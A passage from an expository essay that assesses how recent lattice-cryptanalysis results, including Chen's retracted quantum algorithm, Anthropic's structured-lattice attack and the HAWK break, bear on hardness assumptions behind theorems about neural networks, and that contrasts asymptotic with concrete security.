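The most serious challenge to the general assumption so far lasted eight days. On April 10, 2024, Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. Combined with Regev's theorem, it would have solved approximate short-vector problems in every lattice of dimension $m$ within factors of about $m^{4.5}$. Nobody had previously found even a subexponential quantum algorithm for any polynomial factor. On April 18, Chen added a note, quoted in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024), that the ninth step contained a bug with no known fix, so the claim no longer held. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found the bug independently.

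If Chen's claim had been correct, it would have affected some of the results about networks more than others. Regev's theorem and the corresponding theorem for continuous learning with errors both turn an attack into a *quantum* algorithm for lattice problems. If fast quantum algorithms for those problems already existed, such an attack would have no new consequence for lattice problems, even if it ran on an ordinary computer. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's reduction does not use a quantum computer, so it would still show that a fast ordinary algorithm for perceptrons implies a fast ordinary algorithm for lattice problems. Chen's claim did not provide a fast ordinary algorithm for lattice problems.

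*Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) points out that researchers have spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers and much less time on quantum attacks. In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose 1990s algorithm helped start quantum cryptanalysis, posted a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Known reductions connect this problem to approximating short lattice vectors. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem against Simon's approach and said they knew of no repair that meaningfully gets around it. Simon posted a revised version in October, and the three researchers have not withdrawn their theorem.

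### Structured lattices and the standards

The lattices in widely used cryptography have extra structure that the random matrices in these theorems lack. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both rest on Module-LWE, a version of learning with errors. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and designs such as the messaging protocols of Signal and iMessage also use it.

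In Module-LWE, the matrix of coefficients consists of blocks, and the first row of a block determines the rest. Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 & 4\\ -4 & 1 & 2 & 3\\ -3 & -4 & 1 & 2\\ -2 & -3 & -4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The degree $n$ is the size of a block, and the rank $k$ is the number of blocks along each side of the matrix. The smallest version of ML-KEM has degree 256 and rank 2, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 entries of the matrix. This structure makes keys much smaller, but it gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

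For years nobody managed to exploit the structure of ML-KEM's lattices. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), which is critical of the standard, quotes the designers of Kyber, as ML-KEM was then called, saying that the best attacks ignore this structure. They therefore analyzed the problem as ordinary learning with errors. This is good news for the networks, because attacks that ignore the structure also apply to general lattices, which have therefore had much of the same scrutiny.

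The new quantum attack that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 does use the structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, gives its running time as

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial, only slightly above polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, had asked when the US standards agency chose these systems why it did not accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem. Aaronson now expects cryptographers to fall back on general learning with errors, which is "apparently still standing".

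The formula for the running time suggests why general lattices are safe from this attack. Aaronson stresses, in an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. A general lattice has blocks of size 1, so its rank equals its full dimension and the method offers no advantage. CIRG adds that other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and it considers the failure to find a better attack on them meaningful evidence that they are secure.

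There is also a new attack for ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, applies the methods behind OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to lattice cryptography. For one structured version of learning with errors, with small secrets and errors in a fixed range, the attack takes about $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. That is less than exponential, but far more than the roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps that would threaten even the stronger lattice assumption. The derivation also extends to unstructured problems, and Smart finds no practical size at which the attack would beat existing ones.

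### HAWK and other attacks found with AI

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic researchers found the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The released program recovers a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public (Qtonic Quantum, 2026).

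The attack on HAWK does not affect the problems that the network results rely on. HAWK relies on the module lattice isomorphism problem, in which the attacker knows that one structured lattice is a rotated copy of another and has to find the rotation. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's particular lattice, and random Gaussian matrices have no comparable symmetry. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack does not transfer even to Falcon, a related signature scheme based on a different problem.

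*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes a broader search, in which AI agents looked for flaws in published cryptographic constructions and the researchers then checked the agents' findings. Eight constructions failed. In every case the underlying hard problem was intact, and the flaw was in what the designers had built on it. One commitment scheme, which should bind its user to a single message, let the user later reveal any message at all. A voting protocol meant to let coerced voters hide how they had voted failed to do so.

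The deep-network theorem is less exposed to this kind of failure because its proof rests on the hardness of the lattice problem itself. The demonstrations use better planted vectors than the proofs cover, which makes them more exposed.

Bogdanov and colleagues write that neural networks have not compromised any standardized cryptographic primitive and that nobody expects them to. The first claim remains true, since HAWK was only a candidate and ML-KEM and ML-DSA are unbroken. The second is harder to defend after November. Tsai quotes a statement to Reuters in which Anthropic said its algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards, and CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements soon. These attacks came from language models doing mathematics, which is a different threat from a network trained to crack a cipher. The distinction doesn't matter for the theorems,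 because an efficient algorithm would break their assumptions however it was found.

General lattice problems have held up well, and the polynomial-factor assumption looks about as safe as before. The speed of the recent discoveries is still a reason for caution, because the main evidence for the assumption is that attempts to break it have failed, and people made most of those attempts.

### From asymptotic to concrete security

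Even if every assumption holds, the theorems show only that an attack's running time eventually exceeds every polynomial. None of them gives the number of operations an attack would need on a network of a particular size.

The asymptotic running time of Anthropic's quantum attack is a poor guide to how many operations it needs in practice. For degree $n = 256$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ equals $2^{64}$, which sounds feasible, but CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The gap comes from the constants and the dependence on rank. ML-KEM also reaches higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping the degree at 256, whereas the attack is strong when the degree grows.

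Omitted constants can weaken the defender's security just as much. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof of Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's theorem uses more than $m^{16}$ columns. The lattice vector it produces is a signed sum of one random point per column, so its length grows as the square root of the number of columns. The reduction therefore guarantees only vectors within a factor of about $m^8$ of the shortest. For $m = 100$, this factor is $10^{16}$. But in 100 dimensions, LLL is guaranteed to come within a factor of about $10^{15}$, and it usually does much better. At that size, an attack on the perceptron would only help solve a lattice problem that is already easy, so the theorem gives no evidence of security.

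The deep-network theorem loses further security because its proof bounds an attacker's chance of success against a planted network by roughly the square root of the chance against an honest one. If the chance against honest networks were $2^{-128}$, the proof would guarantee only that the chance against planted ones is at most about $2^{-64}$. The square root is harmless in an asymptotic, polynomial-time analysis, but in concrete terms it halves the number of bits of security.

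Working cryptosystems have the same problem. The cr.yp.to blog notes that the theorem connecting Kyber to Module-LWE is "non-tight", meaning it loses a large factor. Designers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need and adding a margin. One could do the same for collisions by fixing $m$, $n$ and $B$ and calculating which block size BKZ would need. Bogdanov and colleagues do not give such an estimate.
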